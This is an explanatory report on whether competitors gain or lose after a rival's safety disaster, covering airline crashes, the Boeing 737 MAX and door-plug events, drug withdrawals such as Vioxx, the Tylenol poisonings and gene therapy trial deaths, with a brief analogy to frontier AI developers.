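Rivals do little to attract frightened passengers. Airlines usually withdraw their advertisements after a disaster, according to Marketplace's *When disasters happen all airlines are affected* (2015). Savage says they rarely advertise a better safety record because people consider it unseemly and it may remind passengers of crashes, reducing demand for every airline. Savage adds that crashes are so rare that passengers can't tell from an airline's record whether it is safer or just lucky. An airline that spends more on safety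 than its competitors therefore has trouble charging more for its tickets.

### When the aircraft may be at fault

Aircraft makers sell to airlines, which can't switch suppliers as quickly as passengers can switch carriers. Airlines order aircraft years ahead, and they employ engineers who can judge whether a design is dangerous. A crash therefore helps a rival maker only if airlines blame the aircraft and can get the rival's instead.

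An early test came on 25 May 1979, when an engine broke off an American Airlines DC-10 during take-off at Chicago and 273 people died in the crash. Shares of McDonnell Douglas, which made the DC-10, lost about 10% of their value, or roughly $100 million, in four days. They lost about another 10% when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withdrew the aircraft's certificate and grounded the whole fleet.

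Suspicion then moved from the maker to the airline as investigators found evidence of improper maintenance, and the maker recovered at least part of its loss. Andrew Chalk's event study (1986) estimated the net loss at 14% to 22%, depending on the end date used in July. When Gordon Karels (1989) tried to reproduce this result, his estimates ranged from a 1% gain to a 21% loss, and none was statistically significant.

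Karels also compared airlines that flew the DC-10 with those that didn't. When the FAA grounded the aircraft, American's shares fell 5.3% and those of other DC-10 operators fell 2.9%, while other airlines' shares did not react. Rose cautions that investors may have been responding to the FAA's order and the cost of idle aircraft rather than to a loss of reputation.

Passengers soon went back to the DC-10. Barnett and LoFaso (1983) compared its share of traffic on 18 routes in the six months before and after the Chicago crash and found no systematic change. They had no data on fares, so they could not rule out that airlines had attracted passengers with cheaper tickets. After another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, about a third of the aircraft's usual customers avoided it in the first two weeks, according to a study of travel-agency bookings on 14 routes. By the eighth week, bookings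 were within 10% of their earlier level. Airlines did not appear to have cut DC-10 fares, so cheaper tickets probably do not explain the recovery.

Lockheed, McDonnell Douglas's closest competitor, did not prosper either. In December 1981 it announced that it would stop building the TriStar, a three-engined aircraft similar in size to the DC-10. Recession and expensive fuel had weakened the market for both aircraft, and McDonnell Douglas's troubles did not help Lockheed enough to save the TriStar.

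Larger samples provide some evidence that a maker's shares fall further when investors suspect the aircraft. Chalk (1987) studied 19 crashes in which an aircraft fault played a part and found an average loss of about 4% over five trading days. The 1979 crash strongly affects that average, and Chalk found no significant losses for Boeing or Lockheed. Krieger and Chen (2015) found that makers' shares fell by about 0.5% after a crash, then kept falling for weeks if the maker might be at fault and recovered if it was not.

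Other researchers have found no such pattern. Havelaar looked at 67 crashes with at least 50 deaths and found no significant initial loss for the makers, even in the nine that involved a technical failure. Alcaide and colleagues found none in eight accidents. Samples of nine and eight are very small, and big makers such as Boeing and Airbus also sell military equipment, which dilutes the effect of any one crash on their shares.

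A crash can also lower the value of the aircraft maker's suppliers. In *The Influence of Aviation Disasters on Engine Manufacturers*, Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues (2021) found that the makers of a crashed aircraft's engines lost an average of 1.64% of their value in a day. Their income also fell in the following months, whether or not the engines had caused the crash.

### The two 737 MAX crashes

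The Boeing 737 MAX is the clearest case of a maker at fault. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

Boeing had developed the MAX under pressure to compete with Airbus's more fuel-efficient A320neo. It had assumed that pilots could correct any malfunction of MCAS and did not classify the software as critical to safety. The FAA therefore scrutinized it less, as Cioroianu, Corbet and Larkin (2021) explain in *Guilt through association*.

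China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the United States followed two days later. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after 20 months. European regulators approved it in January 2021, but Chinese airlines didn't resume MAX flights until January 2023.

Boeing's shares fell by about 5% on the first trading day after the second crash and by about 6% on the next. Over the whole of 2019, Airbus's shares rose by about 55%, roughly twice as much as the main French share index, while Boeing's barely changed. Too much else happened that year to attribute the whole difference to the crashes, but investors plainly did not expect Boeing's troubles to hurt Airbus. Worldwide passenger traffic still grew by about 4% in 2019.

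The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, did not cause the general loss that Ho and colleagues found among airlines after large disasters. Investigators had traced the crashes to software in that model, so airlines and passengers had little reason to distrust Airbus planes.

Airlines that depended on Boeing did worse. Cioroianu and colleagues looked at share returns in the 20 days after each crash. After the second, they found losses at several airlines that flew only Boeing aircraft, including Southwest, TUI and Shandong Airlines. Most airlines with mixed fleets showed no significant reaction, and China Eastern, which flew mainly Airbus aircraft, gained.

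The size of these estimates is less credible than their direction. The estimate for Southwest is a loss of about 2% on each of 20 days, which would add up to a third of its value, but its shares fell far less than that.

### How much Airbus sold

Airbus's sales rose far less than its share price. The table gives both makers' deliveries of commercial aircraft, from their own announcements.

| Year | Airbus deliveries | Boeing deliveries | Airbus's share of the two |
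|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 800 | 806 | 50% |
| 2019 | 863 | 380 | 69% |
| 2020 | 566 | 157 | 78% |
| 2021 | 611 | 340 | 64% |
| 2022 | 661 | 480 | 58% |
| 2023 | 735 | 528 | 58% |
| 2024 | 766 | 348 | 69% |
| 2025 | 793 | 600 | 57% |

In 2019 Boeing delivered 426 fewer aircraft than the year before, and Airbus delivered only 63 more. Airbus had planned a bigger increase before the MAX was grounded, forecasting 880 to 890 deliveries in February 2019, but it fell short because of its own production problems. Its share of deliveries jumped because Boeing's deliveries collapsed. The pandemic then cut demand for both makers' aircraft, and by the end of 2025 Airbus had still not matched its 2019 total.

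Orders followed a similar pattern at first. In 2018 Boeing won 893 net orders, meaning new orders minus cancellations, and Airbus won 747. In 2019 Airbus won 768, only 21 more than in 2018, while Boeing's total was minus 87. Some customers switched, including the Saudi airline flyadeal, which dropped a provisional order for 30 MAX aircraft in July 2019 and chose 30 of Airbus's A320neo family instead. Most kept their orders with Boeing, and in 2025 Boeing again won more net orders than Airbus, by 1,173 to 889.

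Investors had reason to value Airbus more highly even though it wasn't delivering many more aircraft, because a maker with a weakened competitor can charge more for future deliveries. Airbus's shares more than doubled in value between the end of 2018 and the end of 2025, while Boeing's lost about a third.

### Why Airbus could gain only slowly

Airbus had almost no spare aircraft to sell. At the end of 2018 it had unfilled orders for 7,577 aircraft, more than nine years of production at that year's rate. An airline that cancelled its MAX orders would have gone to the back of that queue. It could often get aircraft sooner by keeping its orders and waiting for the grounding to end, with compensation from Boeing for the delay.

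Airbus could not easily shorten the queue by building faster. In 2019 it was already making about 60 A320-family aircraft a month and trying to make more. Each one needed engines, seats and fuselage sections from suppliers that were also working near their limits. One of the A320neo's two engine suppliers, CFM, also makes every engine for the MAX. Airbus later planned to reach 75 aircraft a month by 2025, but had to postpone the target to 2027.

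Changing makers is also expensive for an airline. Pilots need a separate qualification for each aircraft type, and airlines own simulators, tools and spare parts that fit only one. According to Cioroianu and colleagues, Southwest had 735 aircraft in mid-2020, all Boeings, and had ordered 280 MAX jets. Replacing them with Airbuses would have meant retraining thousands of pilots and running two fleets for years.

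Boeing had designed the MAX to let pilots of older 737s fly it without expensive simulator training, and it had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. Airlines that had bought the MAX to keep a single fleet therefore had the most to lose by leaving Boeing.

Many airlines also want Boeing to survive as an alternative to Airbus, since a single maker could charge more. In June 2019, while the MAX was still grounded, the owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent to buy 200 MAX jets. Its short-haul fleet was mostly Airbus, and a large Boeing order would have given it more bargaining power with Airbus.

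### What stricter certification cost Airbus

The crashes also changed how regulators approve aircraft. In December 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of the makers' own engineers, who do much of the certification work for the agency. European regulators, who had relied heavily on the FAA's judgement of American aircraft, began to check more of those aircraft themselves.

Boeing suffered most of the resulting delay. It once planned to deliver its new long-haul aircraft, the 777X, in 2020 but has moved the date to 2027, partly because of engine problems and the pandemic. The smallest and largest versions of the MAX were still uncertified at the end of 2025.

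Airbus also had a delay with the A321XLR, a long-range aircraft that carries extra fuel in a tank built into the rear fuselage. European regulators were concerned about the risk of fire if the aircraft landed on its belly, and Airbus had to add protection that made the aircraft heavier. The first delivery slipped from 2023 to October 2024. The tank was unusual enough that regulators might have asked for these changes without the MAX crashes, so the crashes probably added less than a year to the delay, and may have added almost nothing.

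Airbus still gained an advantage over Boeing in aircraft development. Boeing had been considering a new mid-sized aircraft for some of the same long, thinly travelled routes as the A321XLR. In January 2020, with the MAX grounded and its management in turmoil, Boeing decided to start that design over. The A321XLR was late, but it entered service with no new Boeing competitor.

### The door-plug failure of 2024

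On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that the panel had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held it in place. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft for about three weeks and limited Boeing to making 38 MAX aircraft a month.

Investors again expected rivals to benefit. Cró, Moutinho and Martins (2025), in *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing*, measured abnormal returns around this accident and seven later events in the first half of 2024, none of them fatal. The study included both Airbus and Embraer, a Brazilian maker of smaller jets.

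| Average abnormal return | Boeing | Airbus | Embraer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door plug, three trading days | −5.95% | +4.35% | +1.56% |
| All eight events, three trading days | −3.69% | +2.11% | +2.50% |
| All eight events, seven trading days | −6.30% | +3.86% | +3.64% |

At market values of the time, the door-plug row works out to a loss of roughly $9 billion for Boeing's shareholders and a gain of about $5 billion for Airbus's. This is the most convincing result in the study. The accident happened on a Friday evening, after the stock market had closed, and the three-day window ended on Monday, so other news had little time to affect share prices.

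The averages over all eight events are less reliable. Embraer's largest gain, 7.4%, came around 1 March, when crew found a cargo door open on an Alaska Airlines aircraft. On the next trading day American Airlines announced an order for 90 Embraer jets, which explains the gain much better. Another event, a Southwest flight that rolled and swayed on 25 May, did not become widely known until June, so the share-price movements around 25 May can't be a reaction to it.

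Three of the incidents happened on 7, 8 and 11 March, so the study partly counts the same few days of trading three times. Cró and colleagues used a statistical test that allows for overlapping events, but no test can show which incident moved the shares. They also estimated each share's normal return from only 30 days of trading. For the February event, those 30 days include the fall in Boeing's shares after the door-plug failure.

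Ferreira (2025), in *Impacto dos Recentes Incidentes de Segurança da Boeing no Mercado Bolsista*, extended the period to July 2024 and found weaker effects. Boeing's shares fell after only some incidents, Embraer's rose after some, and Airbus's reaction was limited. One of Cró's co-authors supervised this master's dissertation, so the difference is unlikely to come from methods chosen to discredit the earlier study.

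The two studies' findings on airlines also differ. Cró and colleagues found no significant average effect on 55 listed airlines, but a three-day loss of 1.47% among those with the most Boeing-heavy fleets and a gain of 1.15% among the rest. Ferreira found that neither the share of Boeings in an airline's fleet nor the airline's business model made a difference. Some of Cró's figures are also hard to reconcile, because the separate averages for low-cost and full-service airlines imply an overall gain of 0.07%, while Cró and colleagues report an overall loss of 0.48% for the same 55 airlines.

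Embraer fared worse after the MAX crashes. Boeing agreed in 2018 to buy 80% of Embraer's commercial aircraft business but abandoned the deal in April 2020. Embraer accused Boeing of pulling out because of Boeing's finances and the MAX, although the pandemic had also made the purchase much less attractive. A smaller rival that depends on money from the company that had the accident can lose when that company gets into trouble, even if the rival's own products become more attractive.

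### What a two-maker market can tell us

Airbus and Boeing make nearly all the world's large passenger jets. China's COMAC entered the market in 2023 with the C919, but delivered little more than a dozen in 2024. So when airlines lose confidence in Boeing, Airbus gets almost all of the benefit.

Each rival usually gains much less from the same loss of confidence when there are more competitors. If two firms split a market equally and one loses half its customers to the other, the rival's sales rise by 50%. If ten equal firms share the market and one loses half its customers to the other nine, each rival's sales rise by only 5.6% on average. Lang and Stulz found that competitors gain from a bankruptcy in concentrated industries with little debt, which is consistent with this.

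An industry with more competitors may be able to respond faster, however. Airbus had to turn customers away or make them wait because its factories were full. If nine rivals each had a little spare capacity, they could together replace the output of a firm their own size within weeks. The slow shift from Boeing to Airbus is therefore good evidence about industries where production is hard to expand, but not about those where a firm can serve new customers almost immediately.

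Aircraft makers are also unusually well protected from contagion because airlines have no substitute for a jet. An airline that distrusts the MAX can wait for Boeing to fix it or buy from Airbus, but it can't stop using aircraft. Passengers have more choice. In Taiwan, some could take a train or stay at home, and rival airlines lost traffic after a crash.

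## When a drug proves deadly, do competing drugs gain?

Unlike Airbus, drug makers rarely have factories already running at full capacity. Most pharmacies can supply a different painkiller the same day, so a withdrawn drug's patients can switch to competing drugs within weeks.

Doctors also know more about drugs than passengers know about airlines. They can read a trial's results and judge whether the harm comes from one product or from the whole family of drugs, which is called a class effect. Regulators have to make the same judgment, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ask one company to withdraw one drug or require the same warning on every drug in the family. The FDA's strongest warning is the boxed warning, which the maker must print inside a black border at the top of the prescribing information.

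In the airline studies, carriers had more to gain if they shared more markets with the airline that had the accident. Similarity is riskier for drugs because the drug most like the withdrawn one, though the easiest replacement, is also the most likely to have the same fault.

### How Vioxx worked

On 30 September 2004 the American company Merck withdrew Vioxx, a painkiller used mainly for arthritis. A trial had found a higher risk of heart attack and stroke in patients who took it for at least 18 months. About 20 million people had taken Vioxx, and its annual sales were $2.5 billion, according to PNHP (2012), an American doctors' organisation.

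Older anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen and naproxen, known as NSAIDs, block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 reduces inflammation, but blocking COX-1 removes some of the stomach's protection, so long-term users risk bleeding ulcers. Vioxx mainly blocked COX-2, as did Celebrex and Bextra, both sold by Pfizer. These three "COX-2 inhibitors" relieved pain no better than the older drugs, but they were easier on the stomach.

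The shared mechanism was also a reason to suspect all three drugs. COX-2 helps blood vessels make a substance that prevents clots, and COX-1 helps platelets form clots. A drug that blocks only COX-2 could therefore make clots more likely, whichever company sells it.

### Pfizer's short-lived gain

Merck's shares fell by more than a quarter on the day of the withdrawal, while Pfizer's rose slightly. In the following week, new prescriptions for Pfizer's Celebrex and Bextra rose 25%, according to California Healthline's *Number of COX-2 Inhibitor Prescriptions Decreased by 43% in 2004*. Pfizer also benefited from a study led by an FDA safety official, which projected that Vioxx may have led to more than 27,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. Relias Media's *Rofecoxib withdrawal from market shakes the pharmaceutical industry* explained that these were in addition to those expected if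 the same patients had taken Celebrex.

American Medical News (2004) reported in October that some doctors already had doubts about Pfizer's drugs. In December the FDA put a boxed warning on Bextra for dangerous skin reactions. Eight days later, researchers halted treatment in a cancer-prevention trial because high doses of Celebrex had more than doubled the risk of serious heart problems and strokes. They had reexamined the trial's heart data because of what happened with Vioxx. Pfizer's shares fell 11% that day, and at the FDA's request the company soon stopped advertising Celebrex to consumers.

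On 7 April 2005 Pfizer withdrew Bextra at the FDA's request, although an advisory panel had narrowly recommended keeping it. The FDA also called for a boxed warning on Celebrex and stronger warnings on most older NSAIDs. Celebrex prescriptions rose in the days after Bextra's withdrawal, according to The Tan Sheet's *Pfizer Sees Celebrex Script Growth In Days Following Bextra Withdrawal* (2005). But Celebrex's worldwide sales for all of 2005 fell to $1.7 billion, from $3.3 billion in 2004. In 2008 Pfizer agreed to pay $894 million to settle injury lawsuits over the two drugs.

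Vioxx's withdrawal therefore hurt its closest rival, because it led doctors to suspect Pfizer's drugs and researchers to look for evidence that the suspicion was right. Neither effect was visible in the first week's prescriptions.

### Where Vioxx's patients went

Collins, Simon and Tennyson (2013), in *Drug withdrawals and the utilization of therapeutic substitutes*, measured the switching with quarterly Medicaid records from 48 states and Washington, DC, from 2001 to 2005. Medicaid is the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The model relates the logarithm of the number of prescriptions to the date of the withdrawal, allowing for earlier trends and differences between states. A coefficient b means that prescriptions changed by a proportion of e^b − 1.

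The coefficient was −0.734 for Bextra, a fall of 52%, and 0.149 for Celebrex, a rise of 16%. The two drugs had the same mechanism and owner, so those can't explain the difference. Bextra received its own boxed warning midway through the six months that Collins and colleagues counted as the period after Vioxx, and that warning probably caused much of the fall.

Celebrex's gain disappeared after Bextra was withdrawn and Celebrex received a boxed warning. In the version of the model that runs to the end of 2005, the coefficients for the gain and the later loss are 0.172 and −0.205, which together leave Celebrex about 3% below its expected level. Pfizer's sales figures show a far larger drop. The model adjusts separately for each calendar year, and the 2005 adjustment could have absorbed much of a decline that lasted most of that year.

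Prescriptions rose for older painkillers, which did not share Vioxx's mechanism. Collins and colleagues estimated that Vioxx's withdrawal raised prescriptions for older NSAIDs by 9% and for analgesics, which relieve pain without reducing inflammation, by 16%. The Medicaid totals below also include the effects of the 2005 warnings.

| Type of drug | Prescriptions in 2004 | Prescriptions in 2005 | Medicaid spending in 2004 | Medicaid spending in 2005 |
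|---|---|---|---|---|
| COX-2 inhibitors | 6.9 million | 2.5 million | $682 million | $257 million |
| Older NSAIDs | 11.4 million | 13.6 million | $79 million | $154 million |
| Analgesics | 5.2 million | 5.7 million | $58 million | $61 million |
| Aspirin and related drugs | 0.17 million | 0.19 million | $5 million | $5 million |

The other painkillers gained about 62 prescriptions for every 100 the COX-2 inhibitors lost. This figure overstates the switching, because use of older NSAIDs was already growing. Their makers also earned much less per prescription, since Medicaid paid an average of $99 for a COX-2 prescription in 2004 and $7 for an older NSAID. For every dollar Medicaid stopped spending on COX-2 inhibitors, it spent only about 18 cents more on the alternatives.

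Collins and colleagues also followed individual patients through a national survey. Of 206 people who had used Vioxx in 2004, only 12% took any COX-2 inhibitor in 2005, while 30% took an older NSAID. By comparison, 43% of people who had used Vioxx in 2002 were still taking a COX-2 inhibitor a year later, mostly Vioxx.

Fewer new patients also started taking the competing drugs. Of adults who had taken no COX-2 inhibitor the year before, at least 2.2% began taking Celebrex or Bextra in 2003, but only 0.5% did in 2005.

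### Was it really a class effect?

Doctors who stopped prescribing Celebrex may have been too cautious. A 2016 trial with about 24,000 arthritis patients found that moderate doses of Celebrex were no worse for the heart than ibuprofen or naproxen. More than two-thirds of the patients stopped taking their assigned drug, which could have hidden a real difference. The doses were also well below those in the cancer-prevention trial, so the results of both trials may be right.

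Pfizer lost sales and market value long before this evidence appeared. Celebrex stayed on the market, and its sales had recovered to more than $2 billion a year by 2006.

Novartis, a Swiss company developing another COX-2 inhibitor, Prexige, had no such recovery in the United States, where the FDA refused to approve the drug in 2007. Vioxx was only part of the reason, because Prexige had also caused serious liver damage. Still, because Prexige was not yet on the US market, Novartis had to prove its safety to an FDA that was much warier than when it approved Celebrex in 1998.

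### Which drugs gained after other withdrawals?

Cawley and Rizzo (2005), in *The Competitive Effects of Drug Withdrawals*, studied seven drugs that companies withdrew between 1997 and 2001. They compared use of the remaining drugs before and after each withdrawal in 124,314 yearly survey records from American adults, adjusting for age, income, insurance and whether people had the condition. The Merck Company Foundation, the charitable arm of Vioxx's maker, paid for the research.

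They also set out when the remaining drugs gain patients:

W × (1 − x) > R × y + P × z

W is the number of people who took the withdrawn drug, and x is the share of them who stop taking any drug in the class. R is the number who took the remaining drugs, and y is the extra share of them who quit out of fear. P is the number of people taking no drug in the class, and z is the drop in the share of them who start taking one.

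Suppose 1,000 people took the withdrawn drug. If 70% give up the whole class, the other 300 switch to competing drugs. If fear makes 3% of the competing drugs' 4,000 existing patients quit, those drugs lose 120. If the share of 100,000 other people who start treatment falls by 0.2 percentage points, the competing drugs lose another 200. They end up with 20 fewer patients, and most of the 320 they lost had never taken any of the drugs.

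The 70% is close to what Cawley and Rizzo found. Of the 79 people in their sample who were taking a withdrawn drug, 71% did not switch to another in its class. The share was 49% for the cholesterol drug Baycol and 95% for the obesity drugs Pondimin and Redux. Some of these people would have stopped even without the withdrawal.

| Condition | Withdrawn drug | Its share of the class | Change in the odds of using a remaining drug, one year after withdrawal |
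|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | Pondimin and Redux | 47% | −33% |
| Pain | Duract | 1.2% | −11% |
| High blood pressure | Posicor | 0.3% | −4% (not significant) |
| Irritable bowel syndrome | Lotronex | 8% | −32% |
| Heartburn | Propulsid | 58% | +54% |
| High cholesterol | Baycol | 5% | +52% |

Several of these changes probably had little to do with the withdrawals. Duract had such a small share of the painkiller market that few patients can have noticed its disappearance. The decline in use of other painkillers is much more likely due to Celebrex and Vioxx, which became very popular from 1999. Cawley and Rizzo point out that use of heartburn and cholesterol drugs was increasing before the withdrawals.

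The obesity result is also hard to interpret. Many patients had taken Pondimin with phentermine, a combination called fen-phen, and phentermine stayed on the market. After Pondimin was withdrawn, some of these patients had less reason to take phentermine, even if they thought it was safe.

Warnings that leave a drug on the market seem to send more patients to competitors. Yan (2018), in *Order of Entry Effect and Effects of Drug Relabeling*, found that demand fell by 16.9% within two years of a new safety label, but by only 4.7% after allowing for patients who switched to other drugs. By that estimate, competitors picked up almost three-quarters of the lost demand.

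Competitors can gain even more when the fault lies in a factory rather than the drug, because patients have no reason to fear the same medicine from a different factory. Between 2005 and 2009, six makers of generic drugs (unbranded copies of older medicines) withdrew many products after the FDA found manufacturing violations. Metcalf and Olson (2016) found in *The Effect of Market Exit* that a competitor left as the only seller raised its prices substantially.

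### What investors expected

In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) studied bad news that led to drug withdrawals between 1974 and 1982. According to Cawley and Rizzo, the shares of other drug companies fell by an average of 1% in the two weeks around each announcement.

Their results for cars, where they also found losses at competitors, did not hold up well. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, reanalysed the data using only the 29 recalls that did not overlap with another. Stephan (2018), in *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, reports that they found no significant effect on competitors.

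The drug result is also disputed. Dranove and Olsen (1994), in *The Economic Side Effects of Dangerous Drug Announcements*, found that in the 1970s and 1980s only the companies that recalled drugs lost value. Just before Congress tightened drug regulation in 1962, however, announcements that drugs had dangerous side effects lowered share prices across the industry. The best known of these drugs was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects.

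Dranove and Olsen used two comparisons to find out why competitors' shares fell. Sales of other drugs did not fall, which suggests that patients had not become afraid of medicines in general. Shares of European companies that did little business in the United States were also unaffected, so investors do not seem to have lost faith in drug companies in general. The remaining explanation is that investors expected expensive new rules for the American market.

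A 1962 American law made companies prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it, which meant longer and costlier trials. Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the American market, though critics thought a shortage of discoveries also played a part. If Peltzman was even partly right, the law also delayed companies that had never sold a dangerous drug.

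Later studies of share prices disagree about whether competitors gain. *Wealth effect of drug withdrawals on firms and their competitors* (Ahmed, Gardella and Nanda, 2002) found that competitors' shares rose in the days after withdrawals between 1966 and 1998. *The Effect of FDA Advisories on Branded Pharmaceutical Firms' Valuations* (Conti, Huskamp and Berndt, 2011) studied the FDA's public safety warnings. According to Reason's *When the FDA Freaks Out About a Drug*, the companies concerned lost 3% of their value in three days and 11% in five, but the value of companies with competing drugs that the warnings did not cover did not change.

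The disagreement is unsurprising, because a large drug company's many other products dilute the gain from any one of them, as military sales do at Boeing. New rules affect all the company's products at once, so their effect is easier to detect.

### The Tylenol poisonings

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. The killer was never identified, but the poison did not come from Johnson & Johnson, Tylenol's maker. The company recalled about 31 million bottles and later brought the product back in sealed packaging.

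Nothing was wrong with the drug, so there was no class effect to fear. Competing painkillers gained customers while Tylenol was off the shelves. But their bottles were just as easy to open and close without leaving a trace, and in November the FDA issued rules requiring tamper-resistant packaging for most over-the-counter medicines.

Dowdell, Govindaraj and Jain, in *The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices* (1992), estimated that Johnson & Johnson lost 29% of its market value, or $2.31 billion. Another 28 drug companies lost an average of $310 million each, about $8.68 billion in all. These companies' shares fell while the authorities were working on the packaging rules, not around the time of the poisonings.

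The timing supports regulatory spillover more than fear as the explanation, but the size of the estimated loss is hard to believe. A plastic seal costs pennies, and many of these companies earned most of their money from prescription drugs. The American stock market was also rising unusually fast that autumn. If drug shares tend to lag in such a rally, the lag could appear in an event study as a cost of regulation.

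Still, rules can apply to companies that have done nothing wrong, even when the company that had the accident is also blameless. Every maker's bottles had the weakness that the poisoner exploited, so fixing only Tylenol's would have left customers at risk from the others.

### Boxed warnings since 2021

A more recent class warning affected market value and sales very differently. Pfizer's arthritis drug Xeljanz blocks Janus kinases (JAKs), enzymes that help drive inflammation. In a trial of 4,362 patients aged 50 or over who were already at some risk of heart disease, 3.4% of those taking Xeljanz had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 2.5% of those taking an older type of drug. Cancer was also more common among patients taking Xeljanz.

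On 1 September 2021 the FDA announced that it would require boxed warnings about these risks on Xeljanz and on two competing JAK inhibitors, Eli Lilly's Olumiant and AbbVie's Rinvoq. Neither competing drug had been through a similar trial, but the FDA reasoned that drugs with the same mechanism might carry the same risks. It also told doctors to try the older type of drug first.

AbbVie's shares fell by about 7% that day. The FDA had also postponed decisions on new uses for Rinvoq, some by more than six months, while it studied the Xeljanz results.

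Rinvoq's sales grew from $1.7 billion in 2021 to almost $6 billion in 2024, while Xeljanz's fell from $2.5 billion to $1.2 billion. Olumiant's fell from $1.1 billion to just under $1 billion, partly because its earlier sales included use as a Covid-19 treatment. All three drugs had the same kind of warning, but AbbVie won approval for Rinvoq in eczema and bowel disease and had strong trial results to show doctors. Rinvoq might have sold more without the warning, so its growth does not prove that the Xeljanz trial helped it.

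A class warning is less likely to hurt competing drugs that work by a different mechanism. In September 2025, Intercept agreed to withdraw Ocaliva, a treatment for a rare liver disease, from the American market after the FDA linked it to serious liver injury. Gilead's competing drug, Livdelzi, works differently and stayed on sale. Its quarterly sales rose from $78 million to $105 million around that time. The withdrawal may have helped, but Livdelzi's sales had already nearly doubled in the quarter before.

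Even drugs that work in similar ways don't always get the same warning. In December 2024 the FDA put a boxed warning about rare but serious liver injury on Veozah, Astellas's drug for menopausal hot flushes. Ten months later it approved Lynkuet, a related drug from Bayer, without a boxed warning.

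## What happens to rival gene and cell therapy developers when a trial patient dies?

A gene therapy adds a working gene to a patient's cells or edits a faulty one, and a cell therapy puts altered living cells into the patient. Developers of these therapies are often still finding out whether their products work, whereas painkiller makers compete with drugs that doctors already know how to use. A death in one company's trial may therefore reveal a fault in a technology that its rivals also depend on.

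The race between gene and cell therapy developers closely resembles the one between frontier AI developers. Several companies pursue an unproven technology with similar methods, often licensed from the same few university laboratories, and the first to succeed gains a lot. A modified virus, called a vector, carries most gene therapies, and patients who receive one usually develop antibodies that rule out another dose, even of a competitor's product. The first company to treat a patient therefore tends to prevent the others from ever treating that patient.

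The FDA can impose a clinical hold, an order that stops a trial until the company answers safety questions. A hold can cover one trial or every trial that uses the same kind of vector, so it can slow one firm or a large part of the field. AI developers don't face any order quite like this.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. In September 1999 he volunteered for a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania, where doctors injected an adenovirus carrying a corrective gene into the artery leading to his liver. The virus set off a severe immune reaction, and he died four days after the injection.

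The FDA at first stopped only the trials that most resembled Penn's. Seachrist, a trade reporter in Washington, wrote that it halted two studies by the drug company Schering-Plough in which patients also received high doses of adenovirus directly into the liver. Dozens of other gene therapy trials continued, including some that used adenovirus in other ways. IATP, an American policy institute, reported that Schering-Plough then disclosed serious side effects in three liver cancer patients treated the same way as Gelsinger. Those side effects suggest that the FDA was right to suspect the method as well as the university.

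The FDA found 18 "serious deficiencies" in how Penn had run the trial, and asked why researchers had not promptly reported the deaths of monkeys in similar experiments (The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2000). On 21 January 2000 the agency suspended all eight trials at Penn's gene therapy institute (Halim, *Gene Therapy Institute Faces Uphill Battle*). Penn eventually closed the programme.

Inspectors also found failures at other institutions. According to the history magazine Distillations, 691 volunteers in gene therapy experiments had died or fallen ill in the seven years before Gelsinger's death, and researchers had reported only 39 of those cases promptly. Many of the volunteers were already gravely ill, and officials knew of no other death that gene therapy had directly caused. But with so few reports, they had little chance of noticing a dangerous vector early. In March 2000 the FDA began requiring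 all gene therapy developers to submit plans for monitoring their trials. Rivals had to spend staff time on the extra paperwork, but most of them could keep treating patients.

### Did his death delay gene therapy by a decade?

The number of new gene therapy trials fell by much less than the usual view suggests. Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* states that view in its title, but the *Journal of Gene Medicine*'s worldwide database lists about 115 new trials in 1999, 95 in 2000 and 108 in 2001. The annual number dropped to a little over 80 in 2003 and was back to about 110 by 2005.

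The deeper fall came after doctors in Paris reported, in 2002 and 2003, that two boys had developed leukaemia after gene therapy for a severe immune disorder. The therapy used a retrovirus, which inserts its gene into the patient's DNA, and it had switched on a gene that promotes cancer. In January 2003 the FDA put holds on 27 American trials that used retroviruses to alter blood stem cells. Five of the 20 children in the Paris trial and a similar one in London eventually developed leukaemia, and one died. The adenovirus given to Gelsinger does not normally insert itself into DNA, so these cases revealed a separate danger.

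Funding also became scarce for reasons unrelated to either accident. Biotechnology shares more than doubled in the six months after Gelsinger died, which suggests that investors were not abandoning the sector. The shares began to collapse in March 2000, along with technology shares, and had lost more than half their value by 2002. Small companies that depended on selling new shares had trouble paying for trials, whatever vector they used.

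Gene therapy was also further from success in 1999 than its supporters had hoped. In a textbook chapter on the case, Steinbrook counts 372 trials registered with the US National Institutes of Health by February 2000, 89% of them in phase I, the first and smallest stage of human testing. Steinbrook also quotes a government panel's 1995 assessment that all existing vectors had shortcomings. Even without Gelsinger's death, most of these trials would have been many years from producing a treatment. The trial counts suggest that his death set most other developers back by months, and that the decade-long delay had several causes.

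Some rivals gained from the shift to safer vectors. Gelsinger's death discouraged researchers from using adenovirus for inherited diseases, and many turned to adeno-associated virus (AAV), a smaller virus that usually provokes a weaker immune response. In 2000, Targeted Genetics, a Seattle company that already worked with AAV, bought Genovo, which had backed the Penn research. In 2017, the FDA approved its first gene therapy for an inherited disease, which used AAV to treat a form of blindness. James Wilson, who had led the Penn trial, helped develop several AAV products.

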